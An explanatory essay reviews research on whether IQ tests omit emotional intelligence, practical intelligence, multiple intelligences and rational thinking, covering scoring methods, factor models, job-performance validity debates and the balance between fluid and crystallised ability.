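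The designers then recommended polling experts instead, so that an answer chosen by 81% of them earned .81. This helps if the experts judge emotions better than the public does, but it still rewards agreement. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) cites critics who think such scores capture "emotional conformity". Mayer and colleagues gave up on asking the man in the photograph what he felt, because that method suits only some questions and because some people react to events in unusual ways. Other researchers take the answers from a theory of emotion, so any mistake in the theory becomes a mistake in the scoring.

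For the second edition, Mayer and colleagues used what they call veridical scoring. They gave eight psychologists who had published on emotion a research manual of 12 to 22 pages for each area. The panel marked every option on 159 items, debated their disagreements and removed six items that lacked a clear answer. This is an improvement, since the answers now rest on evidence that outsiders can check. But it also limits the test to situations on which specialists agree, which may well be the easier ones. The designers tried and failed to make the test equally precise for everyone. A score of 85 has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and a score of 130 has one of about 15. The margin around the 70-year-old woman's IQ of 111 was 5 points.

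Hughes and Evans (2018), in *Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place*, name the lack of objectively correct answers as one of the two main criticisms of emotional intelligence. The criticism applies to some test items more than others. The Geneva Emotional Competence Test, a newer rival to the MSCEIT, includes 42 clips in which actors portray one of 14 emotions while speaking the same nonsense sentence. The correct answer is the emotion the actor portrayed, which is a matter of fact, though the actor may not have felt it. The test also asks how best to handle an angry colleague. The key for those items comes from research on which tactics usually work, and these may be wrong for a particular colleague.

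The answer format can also distort scores. The first MSCEIT mostly used rating scales, for example from "no happiness" to "high happiness", and some people tend to choose high ratings whatever the question is. Huyghe, Hovasapian and Fontaine (2022), in *The Scoring Challenge of Emotional Intelligence Ability Tests*, treat this tendency as a separate factor that has to be modelled alongside the ability. The second edition relies mainly on multiple choice and ranking.

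These changes altered what the test measures. When 221 people took both editions about two weeks apart, their totals correlated .69 after corrections for measurement error and for the sample's narrow range of scores. The WAIS-5 correlates .92 with its predecessor, partly because successive Wechsler tests share many items, while the two MSCEITs share almost none. The new total correlated .91 with the old understanding score but only .38 with the old perception score, so the revised test puts more weight on knowledge about emotions and less on reading faces.

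### Does it qualify as an intelligence?

Researchers usually apply three criteria before they accept a new kind of intelligence. Its parts should correlate with one another, because otherwise they don't form a single ability. It should correlate with established abilities, because scores on different mental tests generally correlate. It should also be distinct from those abilities, because a test that correlated perfectly with vocabulary would only measure vocabulary.

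MacCann, Joseph and colleagues applied these criteria in *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (2014), which is still the most thorough attempt. They gave 688 students 21 measures. Fifteen covered five traditional abilities (fluid reasoning, crystallised ability, quantitative reasoning, visual processing and retrieval), with three measures for each. The other six came from the MSCEIT, with two each for perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. The researchers then compared several models of how the 21 scores might be related.

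In one model, the eight abilities correlate, with no factor above them. In another, the three emotional abilities combine into a single emotional intelligence, which sits under g beside fluid reasoning and the rest, like a broad ability in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. In a bifactor model, which has no such levels, every test loads directly on g and also on a narrower factor that accounts only for what g leaves unexplained. Evans and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 830 people and different emotional tests. One test used ten pictures of eyes, and the others described situations for which people had to name a likely emotion or choose a response. The table gives each model's fit in the two studies, on an index where 1 is perfect and .90 is a common minimum. The studies calculated the index differently, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

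| Model | MacCann and colleagues | Evans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate abilities that correlate | .976 | .939 |
| Emotional intelligence as one broad ability under g | .977 | .939 |
| Bifactor | .973 | no solution found |

In both studies, the broad-ability model and the model of separate abilities fitted equally well. Both teams preferred the broad-ability model because it matches existing theory. In Evans and colleagues' data, a model in which every test measured only general ability (g) fitted badly (.813), which is evidence that the emotional tests measure something besides g.

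In MacCann and colleagues' preferred model, emotional intelligence loaded .80 on g, so g accounts for 64% of the differences in emotional intelligence. That loading is close to the .83 for fluid reasoning in McGrew's analysis. Evans and colleagues found a loading of .70, or 49%. Their figure is less secure than it looks, because they measured only two traditional abilities, each with one short test. To get a usable solution, they had to treat crystallised ability as identical to g, so the .70 is also their estimate of the correlation between emotional intelligence and verbal reasoning. Consistent with this, raw scores on the emotional tests correlated more strongly with verbal reasoning (about .45 on average) than with letter and number series (.32). Most of the emotional items are brief stories, so they may partly test reading.

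The evidence that these parts form a single ability is weaker. In the second MSCEIT, connecting, understanding and managing emotions correlated between .77 and .91 with one another, but perceiving emotions correlated only .52 to .57 with the other three. Mayer and colleagues had also dropped most items that loaded below .20 on the pilot test's general factor, a routine step in test design that makes any set of items look more coherent. Even then, a model that treated emotional intelligence as a single ability did not meet the standard of fit the team had preregistered.

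Later bifactor studies estimate how much of each emotional skill is independent of general ability. Simonet, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?*, gave 821 American undergraduates the Geneva test and nine matrix puzzles. Recognising emotions, understanding them and managing other people's emotions correlated about .29 on average with the puzzles, while regulating one's own emotions correlated −.03. In the bifactor model, general ability accounted for none of the shared variation in the regulation items and about 64% of that in the understanding items. For understanding scores, 18% of the variance was both reliable and independent of general ability, compared with 77% for regulation scores. Simonet and colleagues concluded that the battery supports two usable scores, one for overall ability and one for regulation.

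Regulation is therefore the only skill clearly distinct from general ability, so it fails the requirement that an intelligence correlate with other abilities. The wording of the questions may explain some of this. The regulation section asks people what they would think or do in an upsetting situation, such as blaming themselves or putting the event into perspective, while the other sections ask for the correct answer. People who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency toward bad moods, did worse on regulation (a correlation of −.30), as one would expect if the section measures habits. Simonet and colleagues suggest asking people what they *should* do and seeing whether regulation then correlates more strongly with the other abilities.

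### What is left to predict after IQ and personality

Sceptics can accept all of this and still object that measuring emotional intelligence adds nothing useful to existing tests. Their evidence concerns its incremental validity, or how much it improves predictions based on IQ and personality.

Ability tests of emotional intelligence add little to what IQ and personality already predict about job performance. *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (O'Boyle, Humphrey and colleagues, 2011) pooled the research and found that all three kinds of emotional intelligence measure correlated between .24 and .30 with performance. A correlation of .24 accounts for about 6% of the differences between workers. But Joseph and Newman report that, after accounting for IQ and personality, ability tests explain only a further 0.4% of those differences in that analysis and 0.2% in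 their own. The tests add 1.5% in jobs that require emotional labour, where workers must manage the feelings they show to customers or patients. Joseph and Newman's meta-analysis, *Emotional Intelligence* (2010), found that higher ability scores predicted better performance in such jobs and worse performance in jobs with little emotional labour. The near-zero average may therefore partly reflect opposite effects that cancel out.

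School results give ability tests a little more support. *Emotional Intelligence Predicts Academic Performance* (2020) pooled data on 42,529 students and found correlations with performance of .24 for ability tests, .19 for mixed measures and .12 for self-ratings. Ability tests explained 1.7% of the variance in performance beyond what intelligence and personality explained. This is equivalent to a correlation of .13 between performance and the part of ability-test scores that intelligence and personality don't account for.

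Questionnaires seemed for a while to predict job performance far better. In the same two job meta-analyses, mixed measures explained an extra 7% and 14% of the variation in performance. More recently, *Emotional intelligence and job performance* (2021) reported a correlation of .45 for emotional intelligence of all kinds across 99 studies. *The validity of a general factor of emotional intelligence* (2023) cites an estimate of .30 for trait questionnaires, almost the same as the .31 for cognitive ability. These results would strongly support the critics of IQ tests if any of them reflected a form of intelligence that the tests leave out.

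Joseph, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?*, found that seven familiar measures together correlated .79 with scores on mixed emotional intelligence questionnaires, which means they accounted for about 62% of the differences. The measures were IQ, ability emotional intelligence, three personality traits, confidence in one's own abilities and people's ratings of their own performance. With all seven held constant, the weight of mixed emotional intelligence in predicting supervisors' ratings fell to about zero (−.02). This is a severe control because it removes the questionnaires' own ingredients, and an employer might still find it convenient to measure them all with one form. But the questionnaires' predictive power comes from things psychologists already measured, several of which are not abilities.

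Mayer and colleagues reply that ability tests meaningfully improve predictions of academic achievement and work performance, and that high scorers tend to have better social relations and fewer psychological problems. They wrote the test, and the team includes researchers from the company that sells it. The pooled figures support a meaningful but modest improvement for schoolwork and emotionally demanding jobs, but not for jobs in general.

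The defenders have a better argument, based on how abilities are related. If emotional intelligence is a broad ability with a loading of .70 or .80 on general intelligence, it must share much of its predictive power with IQ. An analysis that enters IQ first attributes all of that shared power to IQ, which would make most broad abilities look weak. The choice of outcome also matters. A test of reading faces is unlikely to predict exam marks especially well, so a fair comparison would use outcomes in friendships, negotiations or care work. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, call the evidence of gains in predicting such outcomes strong but incomplete, because some of the gain may come from measuring the same ability twice.

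Simonet and colleagues found that students' skill at recognising emotions predicted their final grades slightly better than matrix puzzles did (weights of .167 and .131), and that it still helped predict grades after they controlled for personality. But they did not test vocabulary or verbal reasoning, and in Evans and colleagues' data, emotional tests resemble verbal reasoning more than any other traditional ability. The apparent gain could therefore come from verbal ability.

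### Knowing a feeling, being moved by it and acting on it

Calling someone emotionally sensitive may mean that they notice when a colleague is upset, that they feel for the colleague, or that they behave well as a result. Ability tests of emotional intelligence mostly measure how well people notice emotions and reason about them. Joseph and Newman cite criticism that the original MSCEIT left out expressing emotion, perceiving one's own emotions and regulating them, although its underlying theory covers all three.

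The complaint in The Conversation is about recognising feelings, which is a matter of knowing, and it is partly right. Recognising and understanding emotions behave like mental abilities, and none of the subtests used to calculate IQ measures them directly. IQ still gives some information about them through g, as it does about learning efficiency and retrieval, which are also left out. As with divergent thinking, adding one subtest would hardly change anyone's IQ, so a separate score would be more useful, provided it were precise enough to trust.

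Being moved by another person's distress can't be scored as a correct or incorrect answer, and the statement Gottfredson drafted already excludes character and personality from what IQ tests are meant to measure. Knowledge of emotions also doesn't guarantee kindness, so a skilled manipulator could do very well on the MSCEIT. Joseph and Newman point to a 2011 study by Côté and colleagues, in which people's knowledge of how to regulate emotion was associated with both helpful behaviour and behaviour that harmed others.

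An IQ score is least informative about how well people control their own feelings. In the Geneva data, IQ and emotion regulation had a correlation of −.03, so a high-IQ applicant for a job on a complaints desk is no more likely than a low-IQ one to report staying calm when a customer shouts. An employer who cares about composure has to assess it separately. The Geneva regulation items would be a risky way to do so, because they ask what a person would do, and an applicant can choose the calmer-sounding options.

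## Do IQ tests leave out practical sense and good judgement?

Some psychologists argue that IQ tests leave out large parts of what people need to handle everyday life well. Robert Sternberg thinks they leave out practical intelligence, Howard Gardner thinks they leave out most of eight separate intelligences, and Keith Stanovich thinks they leave out rational thinking.

### Sternberg and practical intelligence

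The American psychologist Sternberg divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities. Analytical ability is roughly what IQ tests measure. Practical intelligence is the ability to understand one's surroundings and act sensibly in them. Sternberg considers practical intelligence at least as important in life as analytical ability, according to *Is practical intelligence a real ability separate from general intelligence?*, an article from RIOT IQ, which sells an IQ test.

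His group measures practical intelligence through tacit knowledge. This is what people learn from experience about getting things done, without being taught it directly. Suppose an item describes a new manager whose best employee has missed three deadlines. The manager could talk to the employee in private, send a written warning or quietly give the work to someone else. The test-taker rates each response from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). If experienced managers rate the three responses 6, 3 and 2 on average, someone who answers 6, 4 and 2 scores well and someone who answers 3, 6 and 5 scores badly. Like the expert scoring of the first emotional intelligence tests, this method rewards agreement with a chosen group, and the group may share the bad habits of its workplace.

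Sternberg's main evidence is that scores on tests of tacit knowledge help predict success at work and correlate only weakly with IQ. In *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003), Gottfredson reviewed the book that made this case, *Practical Intelligence in Everyday Life*. She concluded that its two main propositions are plausible only if one ignores considerable evidence against them, and that its six main empirical claims rest on an "illusion of evidence" and selective reporting.

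Critics object that Sternberg's group often studied elite samples, whose IQs vary little. If tacit knowledge and IQ correlate .40 in the whole population, they would correlate only about .25 in a group whose IQs have 60% of the normal spread. A low correlation among successful managers is therefore weak evidence that practical intelligence and IQ are separate. RIOT IQ (2025) adds that factor analyses of Sternberg's own data often find a general factor instead of a distinct practical one.

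Gottfredson also argues that the theory cannot be refuted, because it requires practical intelligence to be both specific to a context and useful across contexts. But researchers can test it by checking whether people who quickly learn the unwritten rules of one job also do so in another. There is some evidence that they do. Scores on three newer tacit-knowledge tests and the practical part of Sternberg's own ability test share a common factor, which partly overlaps with fluid and crystallised ability. Similar question formats may explain some of that common factor.

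Sternberg's allies would use practical tests alongside IQ tests rather than replace them. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, Grigorenko and colleagues accept "solid evidence" that conventional tests predict performance to some degree in a variety of situations.

### Gardner's eight intelligences

Gardner introduced his theory of multiple intelligences in 1983. In *Who Owns Intelligence?*, he lists eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in using the body), naturalist (recognising and classifying things in nature), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He considers the first two central to success on IQ tests. This understates the range of modern tests, since Block Design and the visual-spatial index of the WAIS-5 cover much of spatial intelligence.

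Howard Gardner chose his multiple intelligences using eight criteria, few of which involve test scores. Brain damage should be able to destroy the ability while sparing others, and there should be prodigies or savants who excel at it alone. The ability should have a core operation, such as sensitivity to pitch, a typical path from beginner to expert, and a plausible evolutionary history. People should be able to express it in symbols, as musicians do in notation. The last two criteria are support from laboratory experiments and from mental tests.

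Evidence that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare another does not show that the abilities are uncorrelated. A stroke may destroy speech and spare musical skill although the two correlate in the population, just as a person can lose an arm and keep both legs although people with strong arms tend to have strong legs. Gardner knows that tests of different abilities generally correlate, but he argues that paper tests of almost anything also test skill with language and logic, which would make separate intelligences look related.

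Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's theory of eight intelligences in a 2006 study, which Visser describes in *Beyond g*. Two hundred people took two tests for each intelligence and a separate test of general ability. Most of the intelligences had at least one nonverbal test, which partly addresses Gardner's complaint about language. The scores still correlated positively, and factor analysis produced a large general factor. A mathematical reasoning test and a naturalist classification task had the highest loadings on it. Every purely cognitive test correlated significantly with general ability.

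The musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with IQ. With 200 people, any correlation below about .14 is non-significant, so weak links may exist, but IQ is evidently a poor predictor of whether someone can dance or keep time. Gardner is right that IQ tests leave out some of these abilities, but wrong if he means that all eight of his intelligences are independent.

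Gardner could reply that these were the wrong tests. He would measure musical intelligence by teaching people songs and seeing how quickly they mastered them, rather than by asking them to tell two tones apart. Nobody has built and normed a full battery of that kind, so his theory remains largely untested by the methods he would accept. For now, the evidence favours a general factor alongside more specific abilities, much as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model.

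### Stanovich and rational thinking

Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, argue that IQ tests leave out rational thinking, which means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. They complain that critics usually attack the tests for leaving out things like empathy and motivation, because this criticism implies that the tests cover thinking itself. Their examples come mostly from the research on biases for which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman won the Nobel Prize in Economics.

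One of their problems concerns a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects the virus when it is present, but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus?

The most common answer is 95%, and the correct answer is about 2%. Among 1,000 people, one has the virus and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive, because 5% of healthy people do. So only one of about 51 positive results is correct. People who answer 95% mistake the chance that a healthy person tests negative for the chance that a positive result is right. They ignore the base rate, which is how common the virus is. If 1 person in 10 had it, there would be 100 correct positives and 45 false ones, and a positive result would have a 69% chance of being right.

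Stanovich and West attribute such errors partly to missing knowledge of probability. Other errors come from not thinking long enough. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people, including many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, say the ball costs 10 pence. The correct answer is 5 pence, because if the ball cost 10 pence, the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20.

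In some studies, scores on tasks of probability and scientific reasoning, such as using base rates, testing hypotheses and working through every possibility before answering, correlate about .20 to .35 with cognitive ability. However, base-rate neglect, framing effects and anchoring (being pulled towards an irrelevant number) are largely independent of ability when each person sees only one version of a problem. In a framing study, for instance, one group reads that a treatment saves 200 of 600 patients and another reads that 400 of the 600 die. The wording affects people's choices whatever their ability. When the same people see both versions, the abler ones are more likely to notice that the two are equivalent, so resistance to framing correlates more strongly with ability.

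Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes, is the clearest exception to the rule that mental abilities correlate. Researchers can measure it by asking people to rate equally good arguments for and against their own opinion and comparing the ratings. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reports that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. Much of this research used university students, whose IQs vary less than the population's, but that would weaken a substantial correlation without removing it.

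The three researchers then built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which has 20 subtests and takes up to three hours. They gave it to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 online workers. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017), a reader's summary of their book, reports a correlation of .69 between the full CART and cognitive ability. A shorter version with 11 subtests, taken by 372 university students, had a correlation of .50 with cognitive ability. The two versions correlate .97 with each other, so the lower figure is probably due more to the students' narrower range of ability than to the missing subtests.

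A correlation of .69 between IQ and the total CART score can be consistent with the earlier claim that intelligence and rationality often diverge, because a total can correlate strongly with IQ even when each of its parts correlates weakly. If each of 20 subtests correlates .30 with ability and .15 with every other subtest, their total will correlate .68 with ability, since adding them cancels much of what is particular to each. IQ is then a fairly good guide to a person's overall CART score but a poor guide to whether the person will make one particular mistake.

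Stanovich defends the CART by comparing it with a reading test. Reading comprehension correlates .6 to .7 with IQ, but psychologists still find it useful to identify people with dyslexia, who read worse than their IQ would suggest. This is a good argument for a separate score, though in making it Stanovich concedes that the CART measures much of what IQ tests do. A more damaging criticism, made in the summary, is that the questions usually signal what they are testing. Someone who took a statistics course will recognise the virus problem and apply the rule, but may still ignore base rates when reading the news. The CART therefore shows whether people can reason well when prompted, but is weaker evidence of whether they usually do.

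### How well IQ predicts school and job performance

Evidence from education does not support Gardner's view that correlations between supposedly pure measures of ability and skills valued in the world are "too modest to be useful." Psychologists usually put the correlation between IQ and school grades at about .5. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) reports a correlation of .44 between scores on the US military's general aptitude test and final grades at its training schools, among 224,048 people.

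The evidence on job performance is more disputed. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's widely cited 1998 summary put the correlation between general ability and job performance at .51, and *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) reported that ability predicts performance better than any other trait does, and better than job experience. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to .31.

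The disagreement is mostly about how to correct for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people who were hired than among all applicants. If a company hires the top half of applicants on a test, its employees' scores have only 60% of the applicants' spread, so the test predicts performance less well among employees than it would among applicants. A large correction is then justified. But in about 80% of studies, researchers tested current employees, whom the company had usually hired by another method, such as an interview. Sackett and colleagues calculate that hiring this way usually narrows the spread of test scores by less than 10%. Earlier analyses had applied the large correction to all the studies.

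Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett's team assumed the narrowing was small without checking the data. Most of the evidence comes from an American government test whose manual gives the spread of scores in every sample. Hunter had found that the samples had about 67% of the spread of the whole workforce. Correcting for this raises a correlation of .31 to about .44. (The .51 was for jobs of medium complexity.) Ones and Viswesvaran add that applicants for a particular job vary only about 10% less than the workforce does, so comparing samples with the whole workforce does little harm.

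Ability tests may now be less useful for choosing among job applicants than they used to be. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods. They found that correlations between ability and performance have dropped sharply, and that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability, which they attribute to rising education. Employers who require a degree have already selected partly on ability, so their applicants differ less on what the test measures. On this account, ability may still matter as much as ever to doing the work.

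Newer studies of job performance give lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a correlation between ability and job performance of .16 before correction and .22 after. Sackett and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the decline of manufacturing jobs and to supervisors now also valuing teamwork. Cucina and Hayes find this odd, because jobs have generally become more complex, and complex jobs should depend more on ability.

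They also doubt that supervisors' ratings are a good measure of performance. In military studies that instead used hands-on tests, in which people carry out the tasks of their job, performance correlated .44 with the general aptitude test and .55 with combinations of tests. Sackett and colleagues reply that hands-on tests show what people can do when observed, while ratings reflect what they usually do. But *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do?* reports that only about a quarter of the variance in performance ratings comes from the person rated. If so, even a perfect measure of workers' performance would correlate only .50 with a rating, and an observed correlation of .16 would imply an underlying one of .32.

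The last column of the table shows what each correlation means for one person, assuming that scores and outcomes follow the bell curve. With no correlation, the figure would be 50%.

| Outcome | Source of the estimate | Corrected correlation | Above-average scorers who also do better than average on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades at military training schools | Cucina and Hayes | .44 | 65% |
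| Hands-on military job tests | Cucina and Hayes | .44 to .55 | 65 to 69% |
| Job performance, older studies | Schmidt and Hunter | .51 | 67% |
| Job performance, older studies | Sackett and colleagues | .31 | 60% |
| Job performance, studies since 2000 | *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* | .22 | 57% |

A correlation between .2 and .3 now looks more realistic than .51 for ability tests used to predict supervisors' ratings. Under the old estimates, removing the ability test from a set of six common hiring methods lowered the set's correlation with performance from .66 to .46. Under the new ones, it lowers it only from .61 to .56. Woods and Patterson (2024) argue that the evidence no longer justifies giving ability tests heavy weight when screening applicants, and that doing so can worsen inequality. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski,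 Cucina and colleagues, 2025) supports the continued use of the tests in both hiring and admissions.

### What matters in life and what counts as intelligence

Sackett and colleagues estimate that job knowledge tests correlate .40 with job performance, while general ability tests correlate .31. The two predictors correlate about .50 with each other, so adding a job knowledge test to an ability test raises the correlation with performance from .31 to .42, while adding an ability test to a job knowledge test raises it only from .40 to .42. This supports Sternberg's view that what people learn on the job is important. But tacit knowledge may simply be job knowledge that nobody has written down, and these results don't make job knowledge a separate intelligence, just as knowledge of tax law isn't one.

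Gardner himself insists that an ability can be vital in life without being part of intelligence. He compares the definition of intelligence to an elastic band that will stretch to include music and the understanding of other people, but will snap if it also has to cover personality, motivation, creativity and morality. Stanovich and West set a different boundary, treating rationality as distinct from intelligence. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which funded their work, they want a different test rather than a broader IQ test. They mainly object to people treating a high IQ as proof of good thinking.

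A newly proposed intelligence should correlate with established mental abilities. Most of Gardner's cognitive abilities do, and so does overall performance on the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), but dancing and resistance to myside bias do not. Binet's and Wechsler's accounts of intelligence include judgement and rational thinking. Resisting myside bias means weighing evidence fairly when it contradicts one's own opinion, which is surely part of both. On their definitions, then, IQ tests do leave out a part of intelligence, and a high score is almost no evidence that someone has it.

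## Do IQ tests reward knowledge over the ability to learn?

Critics object that IQ tests reward knowledge, as well as that they largely leave out creativity, emotional skill and fair-mindedness. The article in The Conversation suggests that the tests reward memorised facts, which would favour people who went to good schools over people who learn quickly. The complaint is fair if knowledge makes up a large part of an IQ score and is also a poor guide to how well a person learns.

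### Fluid and crystallised ability

The argument depends on Cattell's distinction between fluid ability (reasoning about new problems) and crystallised ability (acquired knowledge and verbal skill).

A crystallised item might ask what "frugal" means, and someone who has never met the word can't work it out by thinking hard. A fluid item might show a three-by-three grid with one, two and three dots in the first row, two, three and four in the second, and three, four and an empty box in the third. Someone who has never seen such a puzzle can find the rule on the spot and answer five dots.

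Both items test a mix of knowledge and reasoning. The grid requires counting and the habit of looking for a rule along rows and columns, and schools teach both. People usually learn "frugal" by hearing it a few times, guessing its meaning from the sentence and correcting the guess later, which is a way of reasoning about something new. A large vocabulary comes from thousands of such inferences, so a question about a word can test reasoning the person did years ago.

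Fluid reasoning and verbal comprehension change differently with age. In Winter and colleagues' study of ageing, fluid reasoning was highest in the youngest group, aged 20 to 24, and fell more steeply after 45. Verbal comprehension was highest at 45 to 54, stayed fairly level into the early seventies and dropped sharply only at around 80. Studies that tested new samples from the same birth years more than a decade apart found similar patterns. Because the two peak about thirty years apart, they are probably separate abilities.

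### How much of an IQ is knowledge?

Pearson's *Measure more with WAIS-5* lists four subtests of verbal comprehension, which is close to crystallised ability, and four of fluid reasoning. Seven subtests count towards the full-scale IQ, including two of each kind, so knowledge and fluid reasoning each make up 29% of them.

Even that overstates the role of memorised facts, because some verbal subtests depend on them less than others. *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities* (Kan, Wicherts and colleagues, 2013) measured this dependence by the share of each subtest's items that 13 countries had to change when they adapted a Wechsler battery to their own language and culture. The larger the share, the more the subtest depends on culture. The table shows those shares and which subtests counted towards the IQ in the last two editions of the adult test, as listed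 in a Pearson leaflet.

| Subtest | Items changed | Counts in WAIS-IV | Counts in WAIS-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 35% | yes | yes |
| Information (general knowledge) | 22% | yes | no |
| Comprehension (everyday practices) | 15% | no | no |
| Similarities | 9% | yes | yes |
| Arithmetic | 8% | yes | no |
| Block Design | 1% | yes | yes |
| Digit Span (in the WAIS-5, Digit Sequencing) | 0% | yes | yes |
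| Coding | 0% | yes | yes |

The leaflet also shows that Figure Weights, a reasoning puzzle, now counts towards the IQ, as Matrix Reasoning does. The general-knowledge quiz no longer counts. The criticism about memorised facts applies to Vocabulary and, to a lesser extent, Similarities.

Pearson considered taking two subtests from each of the five indexes, which would have cut the verbal and fluid shares to 20% each. Pearson's *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues* says that a ten-subtest IQ would "greatly underemphasize" both abilities, and that the seven-subtest version predicts achievement better, relates more closely to g and shows the smallest differences between ethnic groups. These are a publisher's reasons for its own product, but they show that the weights are a choice. The verbal share rises to two subtests in five in the WAIS-5's General Ability Index, which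 leaves out working memory and processing speed.

The choice matters most to people whose two abilities differ. Consider someone with a fluid score of 120 and a crystallised score of 90, both on the IQ scale, and suppose the two abilities correlate .6 in the population. If F and C are the person's distances from 100, here +20 and −10, a composite that weights them w₁ and w₂ is

composite = 100 + (w₁F + w₂C) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2·w₁·w₂·r)

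The divisor keeps the standard deviation of the composite at 15.

| Fluid-to-crystallised weights | Weighted sum | Divisor | Composite | Scores higher than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 20 − 20 = 0 | 2.72 | 100 | 50% of people |
| 1:1 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 1.79 | 106 | 65% |
| 2:1 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 2.72 | 111 | 77% |

With the same answers, the person moves from the exact middle of the population into the top quarter. If their results on the other three subtests were average, their WAIS-5 IQ would be 103 or 104, assuming typical correlations between subtests.

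At a correlation of .6, only about one person in 80 has a fluid lead of 30 points. The average gap between the two scores, in either direction, is about 11 points, and for someone with that gap, changing the weights from 1:2 to 2:1 changes the composite by only 4 points. The weighting therefore makes a large difference for only a few people. The 70-year-old woman in Pearson's sample report is an intermediate case. Her best scaled scores were 15 for Vocabulary and 14 for Similarities, and without those two subtests her IQ would be about 104 instead of 111.

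### Does reasoning turn into knowledge?

Cattell explained the correlation between the two abilities with what he called investment theory. As *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) describes it, people apply their fluid ability to difficult things they are learning, such as fractions or a foreign grammar, and what they retain becomes crystallised ability. People who reason better learn more from the same lesson. How much people learn also depends on the lessons available to them, the time they put in, and their interest and memory.

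If the theory is right, a vocabulary score is evidence of the ability to learn, because people who learn more easily pick up more words. It would be good evidence only among people who had similar opportunities to learn. The theory also predicts that if two children know equally much today, the one with the higher fluid ability will know more in a few years.

Long-term studies give the prediction mixed support. Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle followed people from childhood to early adulthood and asked whether fluid ability is invested in crystallised ability. They concluded in 2004 that "the answer seems to be negative" (quoted in Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, *More than “just 1 g”?*, 2026). Scherrer and colleagues reviewed eight other studies of young people, almost all of them German, and called the evidence "largely inconclusive". Three of the studies found that higher fluid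 ability predicted larger gains in knowledge, and one found the opposite.

Their own study tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart. Fluid ability did not significantly predict gains in crystallised ability. Neither did need for cognition, a liking for hard thinking, which Cattell's account would expect to make people invest more in learning. Pupils who liked thinking did gain more in fluid ability, and pupils with more fluid ability came to like thinking more. The failure to predict gains in crystallised ability is only modest evidence against investment theory, for two reasons. People's relative standing in knowledge changes little within a year, which leaves little change to predict, and pupils who sit through the same lessons may learn much of the same material.

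*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* cites a similar finding in younger children. Those with better executive functions, the skills of controlling attention and behaviour, gained more vocabulary over a preschool year, but vocabulary did not predict gains in executive functions. Other researchers found no effect, or only the reverse, that vocabulary predicted gains in executive functions. In the paper's own data, on teenagers and young adults, vocabulary and reasoning influenced each other.

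*Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* suggests that some tests of the theory measured abilities that were too broad. A child who loves mathematics invests in mathematics, so differences should appear within mathematics, but a broad ability averages over many subjects and may hide them. This might explain some of the null results, but it also makes the theory harder to refute with an ordinary test battery.

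The strict version of investment theory, in which reasoning helps people gain knowledge but knowledge does not improve reasoning, fits the evidence badly. A looser version, in which reasoning and knowledge both help people learn, is more plausible. For example, a pupil who already knows more words understands more of the next lesson. The looser version undercuts the critics' assumption that knowledge and the ability to learn are separate.

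### Why vocabulary is such a good test of g

One objective way to set the weighting would be to give the most weight to whatever relates most closely to g, but the evidence on what that is seems to conflict.

Individual IQ subtests favour knowledge. Kan and colleagues compared 11 Wechsler subtests on how culture-dependent they were and how much of their variance they shared with general intelligence (g), after allowing for differences in reliability. The two measures correlated .82 in the children's batteries and .83 in the adult ones. Eleven subtests is a small sample, but the more culture-dependent subtests clearly tended to reflect g better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if g were pure reasoning power.

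Among broad abilities, fluid reasoning is the closest to g. *Beyond individual intelligence tests* (Caemmerer, Keith and Reynolds, 2020) combined 66 subtests from six batteries, taken by nearly 4,000 people aged 6 to 18, and found fluid reasoning statistically indistinguishable from g. *Are cognitive g and academic achievement g one and the same g?* (Kaufman, Reynolds and colleagues, 2012) also found fluid reasoning closest to g in two other large samples, but knowledge subtests had the highest individual loadings on g.

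Sarraf and colleagues reanalysed Caemmerer and colleagues' model. After correction for reliability, knowledge subtests loaded .71 on g on average and fluid subtests .66. Of the broad abilities behind these subtests, crystallised ability loaded .81 on g and fluid ability .99.

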